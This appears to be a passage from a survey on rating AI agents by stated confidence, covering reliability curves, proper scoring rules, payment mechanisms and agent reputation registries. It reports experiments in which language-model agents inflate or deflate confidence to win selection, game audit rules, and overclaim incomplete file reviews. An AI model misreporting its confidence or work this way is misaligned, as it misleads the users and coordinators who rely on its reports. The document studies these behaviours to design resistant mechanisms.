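If the coordinator uses flat scores, the rival gets all the work because its score is 80% and A's is 75%, no matter what A says about an answer. A could still raise its score, for example by declining hard tasks while it builds up a record.

If the coordinator uses a curve but doesn't keep updating it, A can exploit the curve as easily as raw confidence. If the coordinator does keep updating it, stating 90% every time would lower A's accuracy at that level to 75%, and the rival would get every task. But A can state 90% on all its easy tasks and just under half of its hard ones. Its answers at that level are then right slightly more than 80% of the time, so A still wins every task on which it states 90%.

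| Method | Selection accuracy if A is honest | Selection accuracy if A seeks work | A's share of the work, honest and seeking work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 85% | 75% | 50%, 100% |
| Flat score | 80% | 80% | 0%, 0% |
| Curve, never updated | 85% | 75% | 50%, 100% |
| Curve, kept up to date | 85% | about 80% | 50%, almost 75% |

The updated curve keeps the coordinator from doing worse than it would with flat scores, but A's overstating cancels the curve's five-point gain. Checking A's calibration wouldn't help, because A could state its true pooled accuracy, just over 80%, on all of these answers and be perfectly calibrated. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, a 2024 paper on forecasters who want to influence a decision, also makes the point that coarse forecasts pass a calibration test just as truthful ones do.

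A single correction factor has a different weakness, because an agent can gain by understating its confidence. Suppose A states 30% instead of 60% on its hard tasks, which it would lose to the rival anyway. Its average confidence falls from 75% to 60%, so its factor rises from 1 to 1.25, which lifts its 90% reports to the cap of 100%. A would then beat even a rival that is right 95% of the time. This doesn't work with a curve, because reports of 30% don't affect the record at 90%.

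### How far "90%" can drift

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, measured such a drift in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it multiple-choice mathematics questions using two prompts. With one prompt, they asked only for an answer and a confidence. With the other, they told the model that it was a strategic agent and put the same question into a two-round game in which the agent earns a fee whenever a user gives it the task.

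| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Average confidence when right minus average when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when stating at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

A coordinator that had learned its curve from the plain questions would overrate the model's most confident answers in the game by about 13 points. It could not detect this drop in accuracy from the stated confidence, which averaged 98% in that top band both times. Bluffing does not account for all of the drop, because the model also got fewer questions right in the game, and Arghal and colleagues could not establish why.

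A simpler version of the game rules out honest misjudgment, because the prompt stated the model's true chance of success, either 85% or 15%. The model then chose which of the two to report. It claimed 85% on 56% of the hard tasks, and on 62% to 86% of them under other wordings of the prompt. It almost never understated its chances on an easy task.

Arghal and colleagues also prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of their two-round game. If strategic agents always told the truth, the user would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck. An agent could then bluff without losing the user's trust, so it would have an incentive to do so.

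Compared with honest reports, the measured bluffing eliminated an estimated 68% of what the user stood to gain from delegating. A user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed would still suffer 71% of that loss. A coordinator with a perfectly up-to-date curve would be in the same position, knowing how much to discount a report of 85% but not which of those reports are bluffs. The estimate assumes that strategic agents bluff on every hard task in the second round, which the experiment did not measure.

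### Why a proper scoring rule fails near a cutoff

The standard way to get honest probabilities is to pay for them with a strictly proper score. With the Brier score, the payment for a report r is 1 − (r − y)², where y is the outcome, 1 or 0. An agent that believes its chance is q can expect

1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

Only the last term depends on the report, so the agent does best with r = q, and overstating by d costs it d². This works if the score is all the agent earns. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, show what goes wrong when the report also decides who gets the work. If the score has weight η and selection brings an extra gain b, then overstating by d to get past the cutoff pays whenever

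b > ηd².

An agent that believes it has a 70% chance of being right must overstate its confidence by 0.1 to reach a cutoff of 80%. With a weight of 1, it loses 0.01 by overstating, so if selection is worth 0.02, it gains 0.01 overall. Tripling the weight raises the loss to 0.03 and stops this agent, but one only 0.05 below the cutoff would lose 0.0075 and still gain overall. A larger weight narrows the range in which overstating is worthwhile, from 0.14 below the cutoff to 0.08 in this example. No weight eliminates the range, because an agent gets the whole gain from selection as soon as it reaches the cutoff, while the loss from a small overstatement is close to zero.

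### Six agents competing for two places

Zhou and colleagues tested this with six agents, two each of the small open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, and two of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In a web-retrieval task with 200 queries, each agent proposed documents, and the coordinator used those from the two agents that stated the highest confidence. In a database task, six specialists diagnosed 50 PostgreSQL faults and discussed them for two rounds, and the coordinator chose two specialists in the same way.

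The web task shows how the models themselves behave. It fixed each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then had the same model give a final confidence under different rules. An agent was eligible to cross the cutoff if its initial confidence had put it below the cutoff.

| What the prompt offers | Change in stated confidence, compared with simply asking again | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
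|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% |
| A benefit from selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| The same benefit plus a matched Brier payment | +0.070 | 51.6% |

Agents stated almost 22 percentage points more confidence when it could get them selected (95% interval about 20 to 25). Paying them by Brier score removed two thirds of that rise, but half of the eligible agents still crossed the threshold.

The payoffs make this a weaker test of proper scoring than it seems. Selection was worth 1 and the Brier payment had a weight of 1. An agent can't overstate its confidence by more than 1, so it could never lose more by overstating than it gained from being selected. An agent that maximized its payoff would therefore have crossed whenever it could. The models that held back were responding to the Brier payment without working out which choice maximized their payoff. A heavier weight on that payment might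 have deterred more models.

### Taking back the benefit of selection

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) had already proposed a remedy. In its example, a mayor chooses between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony based on the chance of rain. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to exaggerate that chance. The mayor can offer a payment that, added to the forecaster's gain from the decision, forms a proper score.

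Zhou and colleagues apply this as *compensated proper scoring*. The coordinator charges each selected agent the exact value of being selected and pays every agent a Brier score. In the earlier example, the agent gains 0.02 from selection and pays 0.02 back, so overstating its confidence by 0.1 leaves it with a net loss of 0.01.

The paper's own design, the *audited pivot scoring mechanism*, adds two more terms. A selected agent earns credit if its answer is right, and pays a charge equal to what the other agents would have contributed without it. Suppose there is one place, worth 1, and an agent believes it has a 70% chance of being right while its rival reports 80%. If the agent claims 81% and takes the place, it pays 0.80 for an expected credit of 0.70. Its overstatement of 0.11 also adds an expected Brier penalty of 0.012, bringing its total expected loss to about 0.11. Under compensated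 proper scoring, it would lose only the 0.012. Honest reporting is the best strategy under both designs, but the pivot charge means an agent loses much more by overstating its confidence enough to displace a stronger rival.

The models needed a tool for the arithmetic. It showed each agent the expected payoff of every report it could make, without pointing out the best one.

| Payment | Average gap between final and initial confidence | Eligible agents that crossed | Selections identical to those from initial confidence |
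|---|---|---|---|
| Matched Brier | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0.0% |
| Compensated proper scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot mechanism | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both designs nearly eliminated the distortion. The simpler one preserved the original selections 7 points more often (95% interval 1.5 to 12.5). Under the plain Brier payment, more agents crossed with the tool than without it, as one would expect if the tool helped them see that crossing would earn them more.

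The pivot charge is more useful than compensated proper scoring when agents miscalculate their payoffs. In a simulation, a program chose each agent's report after adding random errors to the payoffs. The errors changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under compensated proper scoring and 11.2% under the pivot mechanism. Without errors, both always led to the same selections as honest reports. In the database results, too, a program chose the reports rather than the models themselves. The share of successful diagnoses by the two selected specialists rose from 62.7% under the Brier payment to 90.7% under either compensated design.

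Agents can report their confidence honestly and still be inaccurate. Their initial confidence on the web task had a Brier score of 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. The payments only made the agents report these beliefs faithfully, so a coordinator would still need a curve to interpret them. When the agents revised their confidence together before selection, their Brier score improved to 0.198, but the quality of the selected documents fell from 0.453 to 0.364 on a scale from 0 to 1.

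### What the guarantees depend on

To guarantee honest reports, the coordinator has to know exactly what selection is worth to each agent. When Zhou and colleagues set the charge wrong by about 5%, the share of selections that matched those honest reports would have produced fell from 100% to 46.5% under the pivot mechanism and to about 15% under compensated proper scoring. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent whose owner gains something the coordinator can't see, such as publicity.

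The coordinator also has to check answers at random, including those it didn't choose, without letting the reports influence which ones it checks. It can save effort by checking fewer answers and scaling up the payments to compensate, but this makes the payments erratic. With a 10% chance of a check, payments varied 15 times as much as with full checking on the web task and 30 times as much on the database task. In more than half of the cases, the coordinator checked no agents.

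Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, show why the choice of what to check should not depend on what a model reports. They asked models which parts of a question had influenced their answer, then checked a few of those parts. When the checks concentrated on the parts a model had called important, the model could earn a higher reward by calling everything unimportant. When told the rewards explicitly, five commercial models almost always switched between understating importance and reporting it truthfully as the checking rule changed. Similarly, if a coordinator grades only the answers it chose, an agent can keep a likely failure off its record by stating low confidence.

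Finally, the proofs treat each round separately, but any reputation system links them. With a reliability curve, an agent's result today affects the work it gets later, so it might accept a worse payment now in return for a better record. The coordinator would have to work out what that record is worth and include it in the charge. The proofs also don't cover agents that collude or agents that change their answers, rather than their confidence, to get selected.

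### When agents claim a quality score

Some systems let agents advertise their overall quality instead of a confidence for each answer. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten agents with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95, three of which overstated it by 0.35 to 0.45. Sending every task to the agent with the highest claimed quality gave an average quality of 0.55. Picking agents at random gave 0.68, and picking the agent with the highest true quality gave 0.95.

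The result follows almost directly from the set-up, because the three exaggerators made the highest claims and so got all the work. Prakash also varied the number of agents, the share that exaggerated and the size of the exaggeration. Choosing agents by their claims did worse than choosing at random in 10 of 36 combinations, mostly those in which at least 30% of the agents exaggerated by a medium or large amount. In the other combinations, it did no worse than random, even when some claims were dishonest.

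A small test with real models had a similar result but adds little evidence. Prakash limited one copy of Claude Haiku to one or two sentences per answer and gave it the highest claim, 0.95. An ordinary Haiku and the stronger Claude Sonnet had lower, honest claims. On ten reasoning tasks, choosing agents by their claims scored 8.90 out of 10, while choosing at random scored 9.30. Always choosing Sonnet also scored 9.30, so even a perfect measure of agent quality would not have improved on random choice. Sonnet also judged the answers, including its own.

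In Prakash's study, each agent made one claim, which the experimenter set. The study is therefore evidence against trusting an agent's own account of its quality, not against reliability curves. Its remedy is to rely on scores from observed performance or outside tests, which include flat scores based on past results. Flat scores can still be exploited, since Xia and Wang found that an agent can win trust without any false claim by exploiting evidence borrowed across skills.

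### Whether today's agents have anything to gain

Most AI agents earn nothing for themselves, and a model with no memory of earlier tasks has no reputation to protect. The experiments gave models a motive by describing payoffs in the prompt, but the models only partly acted on it. Under the Brier payment, half of Zhou and colleagues' eligible agents stayed below the cutoff, although crossing it would have increased their payoff. In one set of situations, Arghal and colleagues' theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, but their model bluffed on 72% of them. None of these experiments showed an agent in ordinary use raising its confidence to be selected.

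But it is easy to add a sentence to a prompt. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) instructs each agent in its simulated job market to "maximize total earnings", and anyone who rents out an agent could write the same. The motive could also belong to the company that provides the model. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) treats these companies as the sellers, and such a company could use a hidden instruction or further training to make its model state higher confidence, even if the model itself did no strategic calculation.

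Selection could also favour overconfident models without anyone intending it. *MarketBench* (2026) turns a model's stated chance of success, p, into the price it would ask for a programming task:

price = (running cost + penalty for failure × (1 − p)) / p.

With a cost of 1 and a penalty of 2, a model that states an 80% chance of success asks for 1.75, and one that states 95% asks for 1.16. Six models passed between 75 and 81% of the tasks, but their average stated chances of success ranged from 61 to 93%. If costs are equal, a buyer looking for the lowest price would tend to hire the model that overstates its chances most. The penalty makes overstating unprofitable in the long run, but only if someone on the seller's side bears the loss and reacts to it.

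Agents can overclaim without being rewarded for it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents large collections of files to review, with ordinary instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable left 128 reviews incomplete and explicitly overclaimed in 87 of them. This looks more like a habit than a strategy, and a reliability curve can correct a habit that is steady.

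The curve can become inaccurate if the agent's reporting changes after the coordinator has learned it, whether because of a new prompt, a new model version or training that rewards selection. The coordinator can reduce this risk by learning the curve from reports made under the same prompt and stakes as the reports it uses to assign work. For Arghal and colleagues' model, such a curve would have put the top band at the correct 74% instead of 87%.

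## What existing agent reputation systems record

To compute a reliability curve, a coordinator needs records that pair each answer's stated confidence with its outcome. Most current reputation systems for AI agents have a field for a rating but none for the agent's stated confidence.

### Ten records, with and without stated confidence

Suppose a coordinator keeps these invented records for agent G:

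| Date | Agent and version | Task type | Stated confidence | Outcome | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Nov | G 2.1 | Code fix | 95% | Right | Test suite |
| 2 Nov | G 2.1 | Code fix | 60% | Right | Test suite |
| 3 Nov | G 2.1 | Code fix | 95% | Wrong | Test suite |
| 4 Nov | G 2.1 | Code fix | 60% | Wrong | Test suite |
| 5 Nov | G 2.1 | Code fix | 95% | Right | Test suite |
| 6 Nov | G 2.1 | Contract review | 60% | Right | Lawyer |
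| 7 Nov | G 2.1 | Contract review | 95% | Right | Lawyer |
| 8 Nov | G 2.1 | Contract review | 60% | Wrong | Lawyer |
| 9 Nov | G 2.1 | Contract review | 95% | Right | Lawyer |
| 10 Nov | G 2.1 | Contract review | 60% | Right | Lawyer |

G got seven of the ten answers right, so its flat score is 70%. Its curve comes from grouping the same rows by stated confidence. G was right on 3 of 5 answers (60%) when it stated 60% confidence, and on 4 of 5 (80%) when it stated 95%. Five answers per level are far too few to rely on, with standard errors of about 22 and 18 percentage points, but the calculation would be the same with thousands.

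Without the confidence column, the flat score is still 70%, but nobody can compute the curve. If G had stated 60% on all three wrong answers and 95% on five of the right ones, its curve would have been 40% and 100%, and every other column would be the same. The coordinator also couldn't compute the single correction factor, which requires the average stated confidence (77.5% here, for a factor of 0.90).

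Asking G again later would not restore the missing column. Version 2.1 may no longer be available, and stated confidence can change with the prompt, the stakes and the moment of asking. A rerun therefore can't show how reliable G's answers at 95% confidence were in early November. The coordinator has to log the confidence when the agent answers, before anyone checks the answer.

### ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed it in August 2025 (*ERC-8004*), and it went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. It has separate registries for agents' identities, their ratings and independent checks of their work.

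Under ERC-8004, anyone except an agent's owner or operators can rate the agent. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) lists what each record contains: the agent's ID, the rater's address, a running number, a numeric value with its decimal places, two tags, the service used, and an optional link to a longer file with a code for detecting changes to it. The value can measure almost anything. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* reproduces the specification's examples, which include a quality rating, a success rate, a response time in milliseconds and revenue in dollars, but not stated confidence.

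In a later draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a rater's longer feedback file has optional entries for the task, the skill and a proof of payment, and can include any others. A rater could add the agent's stated confidence without any change to the standard, but different raters' entries would be hard to combine without an agreed name and format.

A rater could also record the confidence under one tag and the outcome under another, but someone would then have to match the two records. *Keeping Score*, The Truth Layer's essay on data-analysis agents, calls this matching step "the entire difference between logging trust and reasoning about it".

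Some records contain very little information about an agent's work. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) for agent 54310 shows a success rate of 95, but the "task" was to review the agent's registration and description and check that the agent responded. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) for agent 14645 shows a score of 80, no tags, and a comment that the agent's way of standardizing agent interactions will change the industry.

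The registry's built-in summary is the plain average of the ratings with the tags and raters the caller selects. The caller has to name the raters, which *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation of a software library, explains as a protection against fake ones. Other services compute their own scores. Quicknode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)* gives this one for blockchains without the registry of independent checks:

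score = 0.588 × average rating + 0.235 × distinct raters per 100 ratings + 0.176 × percentage of ratings not withdrawn.

Quicknode's reputation score rewards agents for having a variety of raters as well as high ratings. If nobody withdraws a rating, an agent with ten ratings from ten raters, averaging 80, scores 88, while an agent with ten ratings from five raters, averaging 95, scores 85. Rewarding variety makes a reputation harder to fake, but it means that a score of 88 is not an 88% chance of being right. Quicknode also reports a "confidence" level, which is low for agents with fewer than five ratings or checks and high for those with at least 50. This level describes the amount of evidence behind the score, not how sure the agent was of any answer.

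### How much people use ERC-8004

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 173,473 registered agents and about 155,300 ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Most registrations were placeholders, and on each blockchain at most 15% of agents had a valid registration file that listed a service. Under the tag "review", some raters apparently used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, so the average rating means little.

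More important for a reliability curve, at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Adding stated confidence to these ratings would not be enough, because they don't show whether a particular answer was right. The registry of independent checks could supply that outcome, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed public deployment of it. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, would hold a client's payment until an evaluator marks the job as completed or rejected, and that verdict could serve as the outcome.

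More recent counts are much higher. ASPERN's live tracker, *Where anyone was rated*, showed 2,361,344 registrations and 912,753 ratings in early December 2026, though it may cover more blockchains than Xiong and colleagues did. Only 236,855 agents had any rating, 92% of those had only one rater, and ten addresses had written 34% of all ratings.

### Cairn

Cairn is a public service where agents can look up tools, data sources and other agents before using them, and rate them afterwards. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and tests. Each record has a score from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) and a weight for the strength of the evidence, such as 1 for direct use and 0.5 for inspection only. Optional fields cover the task, the reasons for the score, the kinds of failure, measurements, and separate ratings for qualities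 such as accuracy, cost and safety. Cairn has no field for a rated agent's stated confidence, although a rater could record it as a measurement.

The overall score is a Beta score whose evidence loses half its weight every three days. Cairn calculates the average μ and the remaining evidence n, then pulls the average toward 0.5:

score = c × μ + (1 − c) × 0.5, where c = n / (n + 3).

Cairn calls c "confidence", but like Quicknode's label, it measures the amount of evidence. An agent that receives ten perfect ratings at once has a score of 0.82. With no new ratings, its score falls to 0.72 after three days and 0.56 after nine. By then c is 0.29, below the default minimum of 0.3 for Cairn's recommendations.

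Discounting old ratings this quickly helps when a service breaks, but it leaves little evidence for plotting a curve of reliability against stated confidence. For an agent that receives ten full-weight ratings a day, the effective total would level off at about 43 ratings, or about nine for each of five equally used confidence bands. Cairn keeps every rating permanently in its log, so anyone with access could recalculate scores with a slower discount. They could also plot the curve if the log included stated confidence and checked outcomes.

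Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations with honest, faulty and malicious agents. Faulty agents' scores were within 0.017 of their true accuracy on average, which is a good result for a single score. But each faulty agent had a fixed chance of being right on every answer and never stated a confidence, so the simulations couldn't show whether using a separate score for each confidence level would help.

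In other simulations, Cairn identified persistent liars with an F1 of 1.00 when agents picked partners at random. F1 fell to 0.07 when agents used only partners with a score of at least 0.5 and enough evidence, because nobody gathered evidence against low-scoring agents once they stopped being used. A coordinator that checks only the answers it chooses likewise gathers no evidence about the answers it rejects. Cairn also failed abruptly when malicious raters approached half of all raters.

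Cairn is in use on a small scale, with 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources in its log at the time of the paper. In a separate study, a language model rated three comments from each of 5,000 active agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. These ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' popularity on the site (0.02). A second model's ratings correlated strongly with the first's (0.85), but this doesn't prove that the ratings were accurate, because two models can make the same mistakes.

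### AgentReputation and separate records for each task type

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a reputation system for software work but doesn't test it. Each record lists the agent, the task, the outcome, how the work was checked, how strong the check was, the time, and any later dispute or penalty. The system sorts these records into a separate "reputation card" for each type of task. A card shows success rates, the quality of the checks and how recent the results are, but not the agent's stated confidence.

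AgentReputation uses separate cards because competence at one task may not transfer to another. In its example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate. Another has completed only 50, with 88% success, but has also done 30 security audits, with 85% success confirmed by experts. For a security audit, a flat score would probably favour the first agent. AgentReputation ignores the first agent's debugging record and favours the second, because the first agent's ten audits had passed only automated scans.

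The second agent is a sensible choice, but the example doesn't show that debugging results are useless for predicting success at audits. In Xia and Wang's AppWorld data, competence partly transferred between skills, so giving the debugging results some weight may work better than ignoring them. Grading the strength of each check is also useful, because some outcomes are more certain than others. Xia and Wang could leave this grade out because a program checked every result in their data.

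A reliability curve also depends on the type of task, so each card would need its own.

The next table shows what each system's main score depends on. None of the four has a field for stated confidence.

| Score | Status | Task type | Time | Raters and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004's built-in summary | In use | Only if the caller filters by tag | Not used | Caller selects the raters |
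| Quicknode's score | In use | Counts only approved tags | Uses a limited period | Higher with more distinct raters |
| Cairn's overall score | In use | Not used | Three-day half-life | Weighted by strength of evidence |
| AgentReputation's card | Proposal | Separate card for each type | Recent results count more | Weighted by strength of check |

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes records that include whether the agent succeeded, what resources it used, whether it met its deadline and constraints, and how the client judged the quality of its work. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) combines a fading Beta score with EigenTrust to weight each agent's vote.

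### Designs that do log a probability

In Aizia's *The Honor System Does Not Scale*, each agent keeps a journal that records its predictions, their probabilities and the outcomes. The agent reports its own calibration score, which determines its weight in group decisions. A registry then fetches the journal, recalculates the Brier score and flags the agent if the reported score differs by more than a small amount. The journal could also provide a full reliability curve. But an agent that left its failures out of the journal could still pass this check.

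The project description of *Agent Reputation Network* requires a public timestamp and an outcome record for every prediction. Its sample record includes a probability of 0.63, a time and a code for verifying the contents. If an agent has to publish such a record before the outcome is known, it can't quietly change its confidence afterwards. The project still combines its evidence into a single reputation score, but a coordinator could use the records to calculate more detailed measures.

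### One number, a curve or a score with its confidence mix

A single number is easy to read, compare and use in an automated rule. On the marketplace in AbbaBaba's *Agent Trust Score*, an agent with a score below 10 can take jobs worth up to $10, one with a score in the fifties can take jobs up to $500, and one with 100 or more has no limit. A flat score suits this purpose because the marketplace decides who may take a job before any agent has given an answer, when there is usually no stated confidence to use. A draft Ethereum standard also proposes a single risk score, from 0 to 100, to make agents easy to compare.

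A flat score also needs the least data. By ASPERN's figures, a rated agent has about four ratings on average, fewer than the five Quicknode requires before anyone relies on an agent's score. Four ratings are too few to divide among five confidence bands, even if every rating included stated confidence and a checked outcome. For most agents in open registries, then, the data can support at most a flat score, and often not even that.

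*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) argues for keeping the full history and at least two numbers, a score that favours recent results and a measure of how much evidence supports it. In ASPERN's *Counterparty check*, the service presents separate facts about agents, such as who pays them and whether they deliver, "as dimensions and never a score". A participant in the developers' forum thread *ERC-8004* says that even a score based on plenty of data describes past behaviour and can't show whether a particular action is sound. An agent's stated confidence can provide some of that information, if the agent's record shows how to interpret it.

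A registry could publish the curve with the number of answers in each band. For G, it would show 3 of 5 answers correct at 60% confidence and 4 of 5 at 95%. A coordinator could use these counts to calculate the flat score, the correction factor and the confidence mix, and to apply its own shrinkage. But curves are harder to compare than single scores because they can cross, and publishing them shows agents which confidence levels win work.

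One compromise would be to publish the flat score along with how often the agent states each confidence level. For G, this would be 70% accuracy, with half of its answers stated at 60% confidence and half at 95%. A coordinator could calculate the correction factor of 0.90 from these figures, but not the curve, since G's accuracy at 95% could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. The confidence frequencies are easy to measure because nobody has to check the answers. They would also show if an agent says 95% every time.

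A registry could show a single score for agents with short records, then add a curve of reliability by stated confidence once each confidence band has enough answers, provided it has logged stated confidence from the start.
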